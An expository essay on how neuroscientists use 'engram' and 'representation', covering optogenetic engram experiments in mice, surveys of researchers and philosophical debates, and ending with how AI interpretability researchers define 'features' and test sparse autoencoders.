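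The same method also works for natural forgetting. Mice, like people, forget most of what happens to them in infancy. In *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development* (2023), researchers tagged cells in 17-day-old mice during shock training and activated them with light 46 days later. The mice, now adults, froze while the light was on. Mice that had been in the same box in infancy but received no shocks did not freeze, although the researchers had tagged as many of their cells.

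These results give some support to Semon's use of separate words for the engram and its retrieval. Lashley's lesion experiments could not distinguish the two, because a rat that fails in a maze behaves the same way whether it has lost the memory or can't retrieve it.

### What counts as an engram cell

*Roles and Transcriptional Responses of Inhibitory Neurons in Learning and Memory* gives three criteria now commonly used to identify engram cells. Learning activates the cells, learning changes them lastingly, and the original stimuli reactivate them at recall. Experimenters usually add two interventions. If silencing the cells impairs recall, they are necessary for it, and if activating them produces recall, they are sufficient. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward*, a 2026 review, lists experiments of both kinds.

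"Necessary" and "sufficient" are strong words for the results. In the experiment that the review cites for necessity, silencing engram cells in the dentate gyrus reduced mice's fear but did not abolish it. Activating these cells is sufficient to make a mouse show fear only if the rest of its brain is intact, since the dentate gyrus doesn't control any muscles.

The tag also shows only that a cell was active while the mouse was off the drug, not that the cell changed in a lasting way. That period may be a whole day, while a shock lasts a second or two, so the tagged group includes cells that responded to the box, the shock, the fear that followed and whatever else the mouse did that day.

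*Deconstruction of a memory engram reveals distinct ensembles recruited at learning* (2026) split up this group. The experimenters used a faster tag to mark CA1 cells active in one of four periods of the training session, using different mice for each period. A day later, they activated the marked cells while the mice were in a harmless box.

| Period in which cells were active | Freezing under light? |
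|---|---|
| Before the shock | No |
| During the shock | Yes |
| While the mouse froze | Yes |
| While it moved about between bouts of freezing | No |

The groups had similar numbers of tagged cells, so the difference came from which cells carried the tag. An earlier version of the paper, from 2025, describes two more checks. In the first, the experimenters let mice explore the box for eight minutes before the shock, in case the earlier mice had not had time to take it in. Activating cells from the period before the shock still didn't cause freezing. In the second, the shock came the moment a mouse entered the box, which left it no time to link the box with the shock. Activating these mice's shock cells didn't cause freezing either, so the cells cause freezing only if the animal has learned something.

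The result for cells active before the shock is surprising because those cells should carry information about the box, which an ordinary mouse learns to fear. The experimenters suggest that the shock changes which CA1 cells respond to the box. If so, many cells that meet the first criterion, activity during learning, are not part of the engram that later drives fear.

### Storing a memory or giving access to it

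Activating a group of cells could trigger a memory even if the memory is stored elsewhere. *CREB and neuronal selection for memory trace* raises this possibility for the 2012 experiment. The tagged cells in the dentate gyrus may represent the box, while cells in the amygdala, a region important for fear, store the link between the box and the shock. Light in the dentate gyrus would then cause freezing by activating the amygdala cells.

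The false memory from 2013 fits this reading well. The experimenters tagged cells before the mouse had learned any fear, so those cells can't have held a fear memory when they were tagged. The shock in box B may have changed the tagged cells' connections to the amygdala, the amygdala cells themselves, or both. "The engram" for the fear of box A might then be spread over several regions, none of which stores all of it.

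*From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* questions whether freezing shows that a mouse remembers anything, because stimulating many places in the brain makes an animal freeze. The controls answer part of this objection, because the same stimulation had no effect in mice that had not learned to fear the box. Experiments that don't involve fear answer more of it. In *A short-term memory trace persists for days in the mouse hippocampus* (2022), mice had so little time to learn where some objects were that they had forgotten by the next day. When the experimenters shone light on the connections of the tagged cells, the mice spent more time exploring an object that had been moved than one that had stayed in place. This requires information about where the object used to be, which a general state of fear could not supply. But it doesn't show that the information is in the tagged cells rather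 than somewhere downstream of them.

### Cells, synapses or molecules

An essay in *What is memory?* stated that "there is a clear consensus on where the memory engram is stored", in particular groups of synapses. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed neuroscientists to find out whether this consensus existed. They received 312 responses in late 2024, of which 33 came from researchers who had published on engrams or closely related subjects, and 279 from people listed in the abstracts of a computational neuroscience conference.

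70.5% of respondents agreed that long-term memories consist primarily of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths, rather than of molecular or subcellular details. This fell short of a consensus, and agreement weakened as the questions became more specific. Only 45.6% thought it possible in principle to read a particular memory from a complete static map of a brain, including its molecules, and 32.1% thought it was not. Respondents also estimated the probability that a brain perfectly preserved by an existing method would still contain readable memories. The median was 41%, but the answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so few respondents gave an estimate near the median.

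Most respondents also thought that reading a memory would require knowing the types and positions of at least some individual molecules. This is compatible with the majority view, because a synapse's strength depends partly on how many receptor molecules it has. But it means that the answer "synapses" can refer to several levels of detail. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues compare the situation with genetics. Biologists know that three letters of DNA specify one building block of a protein, but nobody knows the equivalent unit for memory.

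Only 12.1% of the engram researchers and 7.3% of the conference group responded, so the percentages may not be typical of neuroscientists. They are still enough to reject the claim of a clear consensus, because even a biased sample would be unlikely to show this much disagreement if nearly everyone agreed.

The experiments don't settle the disagreement. Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019), in *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, found that the vast majority of studies support a role for synapses but that conclusive evidence is still missing. Ryan's results with amnesic mice count against the idea that strengthened synapses store the memory, but not against the idea that the pattern of connections does. They also don't rule out storage through lasting changes inside the cells, because light activates the whole cell.

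### When the cells change

Researchers who record from the same neurons for weeks often find representational drift, in which the set of active cells changes although the animal's behaviour does not. *Terminological and Epistemological Issues in Current Memory Research* (2020) cites a study of mice in which the hippocampal cells involved in a spatial memory overlapped by only about 15% over 30 days. It adds that the small outgrowths that hold many of the region's synapses disappear within one or two weeks.

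An overlap of 15% is hard to interpret without knowing what fraction of cells is active each day. If a random 5% of cells were active each day, two days would share 5% of their active cells by chance, and an overlap of 15% would be three times chance. If 20% were active, 15% would be below chance. The activity of the shared cells is more informative than the size of the overlap. Yaniv Ziv and colleagues reported in 2013 that place cells active on two different days kept the same place fields, and that these cells were enough to track a mouse's position accurately over weeks.

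Because of drift, it matters whether an engram is the set of cells that changed during learning or whatever supports the memory now, which Semon's definition left open. On the first definition, a mouse may come to remember a place with most of its engram inactive. On the second, the engram can move from cell to cell, and the tag shows only where it started. Semon's phrase "enduring modification" suggests a change that stays in one place, but he was describing what the whole animal could still do.

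In the mice with infant memories, the original cells could still evoke a memory after 46 days. This is compatible with drift, because light makes all the tagged cells fire together, while only some of them fire again when a mouse remembers unaided. Cells might therefore still be able to trigger a memory long after they stop taking part in ordinary recall.

Some changes affect what the animal remembers as well as which cells are active. The dentate gyrus keeps adding new neurons in adult mice. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* summarises experiments by Ko and colleagues in which these neurons rewired the engram's circuits over time and precise memories became general, so that the mice also came to fear boxes that resembled the original. Preventing the growth of new neurons kept the memories precise, and promoting it made them general sooner. We could call this one engram that changes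 or a second engram that replaces the first, and the usual criteria don't settle which description is right.

### Made precise or made narrow

*Optogenetics in neurobiology and neurodegenerative disorders*, a review from October 2026, says that tagging provides direct evidence that particular groups of neurons encode particular memories. Those who share this view can point out that researchers can now use the concept of an engram to make predictions that could prove false. Researchers expected cells active before the shock to trigger fear, but those cells didn't. They could also have found that light had no effect on amnesic mice, which would have supported the view that the drug prevents storage. Nobody could have learned either result from Semon's definition alone or from Lashley's lesions.

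On the other side, *Terminological and Epistemological Issues in Current Memory Research* finds it unsurprising that an animal repeats an earlier behavior when experimenters reactivate the neurons that were active during it, and doubts that we know what this result means. The standard tag marks neurons that switched on one particular gene within a window of about a day, and it has been used mostly in the hippocampus and mostly in mice learning fear. Anything the tag can't mark tends to be left out of the discussion. One example is astrocytes, which are brain cells but not neurons. *Engram cell vulnerability in neurodegeneration*, another 2026 review, describes preliminary evidence that they form engrams of their own.

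Both sides are partly right, because they are talking about different terms. "Engram cell" has become fairly precise, at least when researchers test cells before applying the term. The brain-wide study of 2022, for example, called its tagged cells "putative" engram cells until experiments with light had shown what they could do. "Engram" has changed much less. The vocabulary database Loterre quotes a 2017 definition by Sheena Josselyn and colleagues of an engram as whatever "reflects the neural substrate of stored information". Like Semon's definition, this one specifies a role, but it limits that role to the nervous system. The problem arises when someone uses results about engram cells to declare what engrams are, as in the claim of a consensus about synapses.

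Newer tools can also tag individual synapses. In 2015 Akiko Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues marked synapses in the motor cortex that had grown while mice learned to balance on a turning rod. When the researchers used light to shrink those synapses, the mice lost much of the new skill. This could mean that strengthened synapses store memories, which would contradict Ryan's result from the same year. Or the mice may have lost access to a skill that their brains still stored, as Ryan's amnesic mice had lost access to their fear.

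## Neural representation: what the word is used to claim

Neuroscientists say that an engram represents a past event, that a face cell represents a face, and that neurons in area MT represent the direction of movement. Philosophers call the internal state the "vehicle" and what it represents the "content". When a face cell fires, the vehicle is the burst of spikes and the content is something like "there is a face here". An electrode records only the vehicle, so researchers have to infer the content. They disagree about what evidence they need, partly because they use "represents" to make at least four different claims.

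### Four claims about one neuron

Imagine a neuron that fires whenever a woman sees a face but has no working output connections, so its spikes affect nothing else in her brain. Whether it "represents" faces depends on what we are using the word to claim.

| Claim | What would support it | Is it true of this neuron? |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation: its firing varies with the presence of faces | Recording | Yes |
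| Decoding: an observer can tell from its firing whether a face is present | Correct predictions on new trials | Yes |
| Use: the rest of the brain treats its firing as a sign of a face | Changing the firing and seeing what else changes | No |
| Misrepresentation: its firing can be wrong about whether a face is present | Evidence of what the firing is supposed to indicate | Disputed |

Pohl and colleagues use information theory to measure how closely firing and stimulus are related. They define

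sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s)

specificity = I(s; r) / H(r)

Here H(s) is the uncertainty about the stimulus, H(r) is the variability of the neural response, and I(s; r) is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Suppose a face appears on half of the trials, so that H(s) is 1 bit. The neuron is silent when there is no face, and when there is one it fires either 10 or 20 spikes, equally often. An observer can always tell from the spike count whether there was a face, so I(s; r) is also 1 bit and the sensitivity is 1. But the count has three possible values, which makes H(r) 1.5 bits and the specificity 0.67. Something other than the presence of a face accounts for the remaining third of the variability. If it is the direction of the light, the neuron isn't invariant to lighting, even though an observer can decode perfectly from it whether a face is present.

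Being able to decode something from a neuron's activity is, by itself, a weak basis for saying that the neuron represents it. Visual information about a face enters through the retina, and by a theorem called the data processing inequality, no later stage in such a chain can carry more of that information than an earlier one. The retina therefore carries at least as much information about a face in view as face cells do. If "represents" meant only "can be decoded from", the retina would represent faces at least as well as face cells.

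Some researchers respond by allowing only simple decoders, such as weighted sums, because a single later neuron could plausibly compute one. This rules out much of what a powerful program could extract from the retina. But success with a simple decoder shows only that a later neuron could extract the information, and in our example no neuron does.

Pohl and colleagues require a representation to be functional, meaning that the brain uses the information it carries. They warn that activity can "spill over" into an area that has no part in the task and may still predict what a person does. If the woman says "face" whenever she sees one, our neuron's firing will predict her answers even if it plays no part in producing them, because the face causes both. Experimenters could test this by stimulating the neuron. If it plays no part, her answers would stay the same, whereas the monkeys' choices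 shifted when experimenters stimulated area MT.

Now suppose the neuron fires when she looks at a house. An experimenter who relied on the neuron would wrongly conclude that she had seen a face. It is harder to call the firing a mistake by her brain, since nothing in her brain relied on it.

If you press on your closed eye, neurons in the retina fire and you see spots of light. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa point out that scientists describe these neurons as representing light, not pressure, although the neurons respond to both. On that description, the firing misrepresents pressure as light. But if a neuron represents whatever makes it fire, the firing is accurate, and no neuron could ever misrepresent anything. We can't choose between these descriptions by recording from the retina, because the spikes are the same either way.

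The unread neuron is also a harder case if other cells used its signals until an injury cut the connection. Middlebrooks (2025), in *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term 'representation'?*, brought together five researchers who disagreed about similar cases. The philosopher Edouard Machery said that a map of Paris buried in his garden would still be a map of Paris. The neuroscientist John Krakauer replied that representation happens only at the moment of use, so a memory that nobody is recalling isn't a representation. On his definition, an engram doesn't represent anything until the animal recalls the memory. The philosopher Rosa Cao objected that a memory the brain can reliably retrieve still exists between recalls, and that losing such memories is what people fear about Alzheimer's disease.

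### The Favela and Machery survey

Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, used a survey to test how researchers apply the word "representation". They sent 14,338 emails, many of which university servers blocked, and also advertised the survey online. 736 people completed it. Judging from the published statistics, the analysis covered about 520 people after exclusions, roughly a third of them neuroscientists and the rest psychologists and philosophers.

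Favela and Machery had participants read short descriptions of invented experiments in which someone's brain responds to faces. Participants then rated six statements from 1 ("strongly agree") to 7 ("strongly disagree"). In three of the statements, the brain activity represents the stimulus, is about it or identifies it, which all imply that the activity stands for something. In two causal statements, the activity responds to the stimulus or processes it. In the last, it carries information about the stimulus. In three of their four experiments, Favela and Machery randomly gave each participant one of two versions of the description.

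| What the descriptions varied | Result for "represents" |
|---|---|
| A single neuron or a whole brain area | No clear difference |
| Response to faces only, or to faces and houses | Psychologists agreed more when the response was to faces only; no significant effect among neuroscientists |
| Activity that merely correlates with faces, or is also part of a wider network | No significant effect |
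| Nothing: an area that responds to faces responds once to a house | Neuroscientists and psychologists tended to reject the idea that the brain had made an error |

The overwhelming majority of participants also said that cognition involves representations. Yet when neuroscientists and psychologists were asked whether particular brain activity represented a face, their average answer was "neither agree nor disagree". They were more willing to say that it responded to faces, processed them or carried information about them. Their ratings clustered around the middle of the scale, so the average wasn't the result of strong agreement and strong disagreement cancelling out.

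Favela and Machery conclude that the concept is both "unclear" and "confused". A concept is unclear if applying it commits people to little. Someone who calls brain activity a representation apparently needn't have a view on how large the vehicle is or whether the brain uses it. A concept is confused if it lumps together two kinds of thing. Smoke is a natural sign of fire and can't be wrong about it, whereas a map can be wrong about a city. Most philosophers think that only things that can be wrong are representations. Neuroscientists are reluctant to speak of errors, so Favela and Machery infer that they use one word for both kinds.

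Low confidence may have causes other than a bad concept. Richmond (2023), in a commentary on the survey, notes in passing that scientists may be less confident when philosophers are asking, since philosophers tend to be very particular about how they define representation. The participants also had only short descriptions, so they may have known too little to judge. That objection is strongest for the experiment on error. If a brain area responds once to a house, the response might be an error, but it might also be noise or reflect a function nobody has discovered. A reader raised this point in the comments on Favela and Machery's *Precis of “Investigating the Concept of Representation”*. Favela and Machery conceded that their data couldn't rule it out, but replied that the area in the description was well known for processing faces, so a response to a house should have looked like an error.

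The experiment on function offers some evidence against the objection. If lack of information caused the uncertainty, telling participants that the area belonged to a wider network should have reduced it, but this had no detectable effect on their answers about "represents". Still, an area can belong to a network without its activity being used as a sign of a face. Baker, in *Commentary on Favela and Machery*, proposes varying the network's size and evolutionary age to see whether scientists care what the activity is for. Describing an experiment like the one in area MT would also help. If neuroscientists still wouldn't say that those neurons represent movement, thin descriptions would be an unlikely reason.

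Richmond's more fundamental criticism is that concepts do more than sort things into categories. Scientists model misinformation as a virus and traffic as a fluid. If we asked them whether traffic is a fluid, they'd probably hesitate too, and we'd learn nothing about whether the comparison is useful. "Representation" may similarly help people come up with useful questions and models even if they can't say exactly what counts as a representation. The survey therefore shows that scientists don't have a sharp category, but it doesn't show that the word is useless to them.

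### Representation or causal relay

The philosopher William Ramsey has argued, most fully in his 2007 book *Representation Reconsidered*, that much of what neuroscientists call representation is only cause and effect. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A state counts as a representation only if it does a distinctively representational job in the system.
2. Being reliably caused by X, and causing something else in turn, is not such a job, because many things that represent nothing do the same.
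3. Neuroscientists often call a cell a representation of X merely because X makes it fire and its firing affects other cells.
4. Such cells have therefore not been shown to represent anything.

The switch in a refrigerator door illustrates the second premise. Its position correlates with the door's, an observer could decode the door's position from it, and it controls the lamp. But we can explain why the lamp comes on without saying that the switch represents the door. Ramsey holds that we can also explain what many feature detectors do without calling them representations, even when later cells respond to their firing.

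Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) gives one of the most developed replies. Shea looks at what a system achieves and why it came to achieve it, for example through evolution or learning. On his account, a state represents X if it carries information about X or has a structure that matches X, and this relation helps explain the system's success. The system must also be able to achieve the outcome in a range of circumstances, which the switch can't do. *Experimental philosophy of science* (2026) describes the account as requiring a representation to have a certain kind of history.

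The monkeys in the MT experiments earned a drink for each correct answer. They usually succeed because certain neurons' firing correlates with upward movement and causes them to report it. On Shea's account, if an electrode causes that firing while the dots are moving down, and the monkey reports upward movement, the neurons have misrepresented the movement, which explains why the monkey failed. The neuron with no connections explains no successes or failures, so on this account it represents nothing.

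Sprevak and Fallon's *Intro to the Symposium*, from a special issue on representation in neuroscience and AI, summarises Krakauer and Ramsey's criticism of Pohl and colleagues. Krakauer and Ramsey argue that treating a neural state as a "causal mediator" explains and predicts just as much as treating it as a representation. They want a higher standard of evidence for calling a state a representation, based for example on how higher-level operations in the brain "consume" it.

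In the MT task, knowing what causes the firing and what the firing causes does seem to be enough to predict the monkey's choices. The dispute is about whether to explain the monkey's eye movement or its success. The causal chain is enough to explain the eye movement, but success also depends on how the firing relates to the dots. The causal-relay description is less convincing when an animal uses neural activity that represents something absent, as when a rat plans a route through a place it can't see. That place isn't acting on the rat's senses, so the activity can't simply relay a signal from it.

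### The experimenter's code

The neuroscientist Romain Brette made a related criticism in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (2019). He objects to the idea that neurons "encode" properties of the world in spikes that the rest of the brain then decodes. Part of his argument goes like this:

1. To find a neural code, an experimenter varies a property such as orientation and records how the firing changes.
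2. The resulting relation depends on other details of the experiment, such as contrast, which the firing rate alone doesn't reveal.
3. The experimenter knows those details and can see the stimulus, so he can work out what a given rate means.
4. The brain has only the spikes, and can't look at the stimulus separately to learn the code.
5. The code therefore describes what the experimenter can infer, and doesn't explain how the brain perceives.

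Brette also thinks the metaphor gives a false picture of causes. In his view, spikes act on other cells rather than waiting to be read like messages, and they do so in a system whose actions change what it senses next.

The second premise is clearly right for single cells, whose firing often depends on several properties at once. But other cells can supply the missing information, and a later cell can use the code without knowing it, as long as evolution or learning has given it connections that lead to the right behaviour. Brette's argument works best against studies that stop at decoding, because the experimenter may be the only one who has read the code.

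The philosopher Frances Egan accepts that researchers supply the content, but doesn't think this is a mistake. In the discussion with Middlebrooks, she argued that people always attribute content for practical purposes. Neuroscientists give causal explanations of abilities that we already describe in terms of success and failure, such as seeing depth or picking up a cup without knocking it over. Saying that a state represents an edge connects the causal explanation to the ability, because the state can then be accurate or inaccurate. Attributing content also picks out the part of a complicated process that matters for the explanation, such as the link between a frog's neural activity and a fly. She thinks physiologists don't describe digestion in terms of representation because they don't need to show that its outputs make sense given its inputs.

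Egan's view avoids Ramsey's demand by giving the job to the description instead of the neural state. It also explains Krakauer's observation that neuroscientists rarely use "represents" for the spinal cord's stretch reflex, but often use it for the same kind of correlation in the prefrontal cortex, where the tasks are more cognitive. Machery thought this could be tested by analysing the text of published papers.

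Krakauer thinks the habit is harmful because it makes a correlation look like an explanation of thought. Machery based a different objection on the survey. If "represents" were just a convenient way to talk about causes, scientists should have accepted it about as readily as "responds to", and they didn't. This counts against the two expressions meaning the same to them, but Egan can reply that they reserve "represents" for cases where it serves a purpose. However, her view implies that we can't discover what a neuron really represents independently of what we want to explain, which is a serious drawback for anyone who hopes to find out what a brain believes by looking inside it.

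### Looking for maps in the brain

Some philosophers think that representations are real parts of the brain that work like maps or models. Facchin, in *Neural Representations Unobserved*, argues that nobody has found any:

1. To explain a cognitive ability is to identify the physical parts that produce it.
2. If representations are among those parts, their content must make a causal difference.
3. Content can do this only if the vehicle's own structure resembles what it represents, as a map's layout resembles a landscape.
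4. We should be able to observe such vehicles, as we can observe other parts of the brain.
5. Nobody has observed them in the responses of single neurons, in neuronal maps or in activation spaces.
6. We must therefore give up either neural representations or this kind of explanation.

Facchin uses a standard definition with four conditions. The vehicle must be structurally similar to its target, the similarity must guide the system's actions, this must be possible when the target is absent, and the system must be able to detect errors. He counts a vehicle as similar if its parts match parts of the target one to one, and a relation between the vehicle's parts mirrors a relation between the target's parts. In symbols,

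if vₐ R v_b, then tₐ R* t_b

On a map, R could be "is to the left of" and R* "is to the west of". A dot that stood for both Paris and Rome would break the one-to-one rule. A place cell that fired in two separate parts of a room would also break it, if each cell counted as one part of the map.

How much such violations matter depends on how strictly we apply the definition. For Facchin, a map that wrongly shows Rome north of Paris is still a map, though an inaccurate one. If so, a neural map should be able to contain mistakes too. Otherwise nothing could misrepresent by having the wrong structure. The definition also requires only some of the parts to match, so a few mismatches don't rule out a map.

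Many defenders of neural representation would reject the third premise. Shea allows a state to represent something by carrying information about it, without resembling it, and Egan's account doesn't require content to cause anything. Facchin's argument is therefore a problem mainly for those who accept his first three premises.

Others think we can reasonably believe in a representation without first observing it. Sprevak and Fallon report Kenneth Aizawa's view that scientists may infer unseen states from the behaviour those states explain, as Semon inferred the engram from a dog's behaviour. In the same special issue, Daniel Burnston and Tomás Ryan, who led the experiments on mice with amnesia, suggest that "representation" should refer to "latent structures" that govern the behaviour of the whole organism. These structures could take many physical forms, and we might learn little about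 them from what makes a single neuron fire.

### Ambiguity and progress

Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa think critics are asking for precision too early. In their view, scientists use a concept to guide research as well as to label what they have already found, and the goal of using "neural representation" is to explain how nervous systems produce abilities such as perception, memory and decision-making. Nobody yet knows what those explanations will look like. The relevant vehicles might be single neurons, networks or patterns that change over time. Researchers also don't know which properties of the world will matter, and even abilities such as "working memory" have several definitions. If researchers settled on one kind of representation now, they might exclude the right one.

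Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa reject using the word "representation" merely for professional advantage, or in work that doesn't serve its explanatory goal. But they don't think philosophers should rule out lines of research by argument alone. They point out that the success of deep learning made many people reconsider whether representations have to resemble symbols or ordinary beliefs.

A reader replied to their summary that scientists won't know when they have reached an unspecified goal, and that no number of firing-rate correlations can settle what something means. The first objection is too strong, since researchers can tell whether an explanation lets them predict and change behaviour. The second is right about correlations, but how the brain uses a signal is further evidence. Visual processing depends on how retinal neurons respond to light, which is a reason to say that these neurons represent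 light and not pressure.

But the argument for ambiguity only justifies leaving open what scientists can't yet know, such as which vehicles and contents will explain perception. Scientists do know whether they have decoded a face from a neuron's firing or shown that the brain uses that firing, so leaving readers to guess which they mean doesn't keep any scientific possibility open.

### Reform, elimination or toleration

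Favela and Machery's position has shifted. In *The Untenable Status Quo* (2022), a preprint about the same survey, they argued that scientists should reform the concept or stop using it. In the published paper, they stayed neutral between the two. In their later precis, they added the option of living with the imprecision, as biologists have done with "gene". A looser word can help people in different fields talk to each other.

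Pohl and colleagues offer the most detailed attempt at reform. Their framework sorts experiments and methods by which of four dimensions they provide evidence for: sensitivity, specificity, invariance and functionality. This separates the question of whether information can be decoded from the question of whether the brain uses it. They present the framework as a description of what neuroscientists have been doing all along.

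However, none of the four dimensions is a test for misrepresentation. Pohl and colleagues allow for inaccurate representations. For example, they treat a novice's belief that some other tree is a beech as a case of low sensitivity. But suppose a neural state occurs whenever the novice sees a beech or a hornbeam. It may wrongly represent hornbeams as beeches, or correctly represent "beech or hornbeam", and its sensitivity to tree species is the same either way. To decide between the two, we'd have to know what the state is supposed to do. This is why Baker wants to tie the word "representation" to evolution, development and learning, and to keep it for states that can be wrong.

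Machery has become sceptical of philosophers' proposed reforms, because scientists either ignore the new definition or soon change it. Cao answered that scientists had managed to make "temperature" precise, though Machery noted that this took hundreds of years. The Transmitter's *What are we talking about?*, an essay by a group with conflicting views, more modestly proposes a catalogue of the different senses, so that authors can state which one they mean without agreeing on the best.

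Luis Favela would prefer to drop the word "representation", as would some researchers who think the brain is better described as a system that changes over time as it interacts with a body. The Transmitter's essay gives the example of a circuit that drives walking without explicitly representing a leg. *Representation crisis* (2024) argues that people do develop mental representations, but through a lifetime in a culture and not through neural processes alone. The survey suggests that dropping the word would be easier than it sounds, since scientists are already comfortable with "responds to" and "carries information about". But these phrases don't express misrepresentation, so anyone who thinks a brain state can be wrong would need a new word for that.

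Cao would accept several meanings as long as nobody shifts between them. Krakauer doubts that people can keep them apart, and says that students have come to him confused. Both are guessing about how the word affects research, but scientists could measure those effects. *Experimental philosophy of science* proposes giving groups of scientists the same task, prompting each group with a different concept, and comparing how they do. It cites a study in which laypeople assigned causes differently depending on whether they had read about a system's functions or its mechanisms. A similar experiment could have some neuroscientists read that an area "represents" faces and others that it "responds to" them, then count how many in each group wrongly conclude that the brain must use the activity.

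Until someone does this, the best case for reform comes from disputes that the word has made harder to settle. Favela and Machery describe one such dispute. When people think about the meaning of a concept, areas of the brain that control movement sometimes become active. Some researchers take this activity to be part of how the brain represents the concept, while critics say it is incidental. Both sides accept the correlation but disagree about whether the brain uses the activity to understand the concept. More scans showing the same activity can't settle that, but disrupting the activity and testing what people still understand could.

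## What "feature" means in AI interpretability

Interpretability researchers use "feature" much as neuroscientists use "representation", to make claims of quite different strengths. When Elhage and colleagues built their toy models of superposition in 2022, they wanted one word for everything researchers had found artificial units responding to, from curves to famous people. They considered three definitions and weren't fully satisfied with any of them.

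Defining a feature as any function of the input is too broad, because it would include "cat plus car", which seems to be a mixture of two features. Restricting features to properties that people understand is too narrow, since a network that predicts the shapes of proteins might rely on a chemical structure that no chemist has recognised yet. "Toy Models of Superposition" mostly uses a third definition, that a feature is a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. The paper acknowledges that this is slightly circular. It is also hard to apply, because checking whether a property qualifies would mean training the larger network.

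Other researchers use "feature" for a direction in activation space, an entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, a basic step of the network's algorithm, or a variable inside the network that one can intervene on. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which these definitions pick out different features. A network's inputs are circles, squares and triangles in red, green or blue. Suppose the network computes colour and shape separately, with one direction for each colour and one for each shape. An autoencoder with nine entries might still learn one entry for each combination, such as "blue square".

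| A feature is... | Is "blue square" a feature of this network? | Vehicle or content? |
|---|---|---|
| a property of the input | Yes | Content |
| a direction in activation space | Yes, the one halfway between "blue" and "square" | Vehicle |
| a property that a large enough network would give its own neuron | Nobody knows without training one | Content |
| an entry in an autoencoder's dictionary | Yes with nine entries, no with one entry per colour and shape | Vehicle |
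| a basic step of the network's algorithm | No, the network handles colour and shape separately | Vehicle |
| a variable one can intervene on | Yes, adding the direction makes the network report a blue square | Vehicle |

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) complains that researchers use "feature" sometimes for a part of the network and sometimes for a property of the input, which confuses a representation's vehicle with its content. The confusion matters when people count features. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) notes that Anthropic's researchers thought their largest dictionary, with about 34 million entries, was orders of magnitude short of a complete set of features, but never said exactly what a complete set would be. The entries are vehicles, and the researchers chose how many to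 have before training, so the size of the dictionary doesn't show how many contents the model represents.

The recent survey by Barez and colleagues distinguishes vehicle from content. It defines a feature as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation predicts the presence of a concept and is causally relevant to it. A concept is a unit of information that one can recognise in other contexts, whether or not people have a word for it. But the survey also describes features as representations of concepts that humans can interpret. The unrecognised chemical structure could have a feature under the formal definition, but not under this description.

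### The linear representation hypothesis

Most work on features assumes some version of the linear representation hypothesis. As Barez and colleagues state it, a concept (the content) corresponds to a direction φ in activation space (the vehicle). How far the activations h extend along φ roughly measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding φ to the activations should change the model's behaviour accordingly.

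In its weak form, the hypothesis holds that some concepts work like this. In its strong form, all of them do, and any activation vector is approximately a sum of such directions:

h ≈ Σ αᵢφᵢ

where αᵢ is the strength of concept i for the current input.

The weak form has a lot of support. Researchers can read many concepts from activations with linear probes and steer models by adding single directions to the activations. Elhage and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect linear representations. Most of a network's computation is weighted sums, so a unit in the next layer can pick out a direction in one step, while a more complicated arrangement would usually take several layers to decode.

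Days of the week are the standard exception to the strong form. Leask and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Joshua Engels and colleagues that a group of dictionary entries for the language model GPT-2 together arranges the names of the days in a circle. In an idealised version, the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at the far right. Along the horizontal direction, Monday is at 1, but Tuesday and Sunday are both at 0.62, so this direction can't distinguish them. The vertical direction can, because Tuesday is at 0.78 and Sunday at −0.78. No single direction can capture the cyclic order of the days, because a line doesn't loop back to its start.

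Whether this refutes the strong form depends on what counts as a feature. If "day of the week" is one feature, it has no single direction. But one could also say that the network has two linear features, the horizontal and vertical positions. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be. Without a definition of "feature", a defender of the strong form can always redescribe a counterexample.

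Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, argue that many concepts lie along such curved shapes, called manifolds. A sparse autoencoder can capture a manifold with a small group of entries that together span it, such as the two axes of the circle, or with many entries that each cover one stretch of it, such as one for each day. A researcher who examined the entries for the seven days one at a time might label them all correctly and still miss that they form a cycle.

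Barez and colleagues list other exceptions, including algorithms that depend on nonlinear steps and features spread over several interacting subspaces. They conclude that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings rather than a universal law.

### The same data, different features

Training an autoencoder starts from random numbers set by a "seed". If the method finds the features a network has, changing the seed shouldn't change which features it finds. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on Pythia 160M, a small language model. They trained two autoencoders with 32,768 entries each on the same 8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), in the same order, with different seeds.

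The entries come in no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs the entries of the two dictionaries one-to-one and makes the average similarity as high as possible. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Each entry has one vector for detecting its feature and another for rebuilding the activations. Paulo and Belrose counted an entry as shared only if both vectors led to the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees. Unrelated directions are unlikely to be that similar, because in a space with hundreds of dimensions they are nearly always close to perpendicular.

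Paulo and Belrose found that two autoencoders trained with different random seeds shared only 42% of their dictionary entries. After they trained seven more, about 35% of an average dictionary's entries appeared in none of the other eight. On Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, two dictionaries of about 131,000 entries trained with different seeds shared 30%.

Some of the unshared entries were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a written description of it predicted its activity well, scoring 0.87 out of 1. Its similarity to its partner in the other dictionary was 0.10. Any single run therefore misses some interpretable features. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

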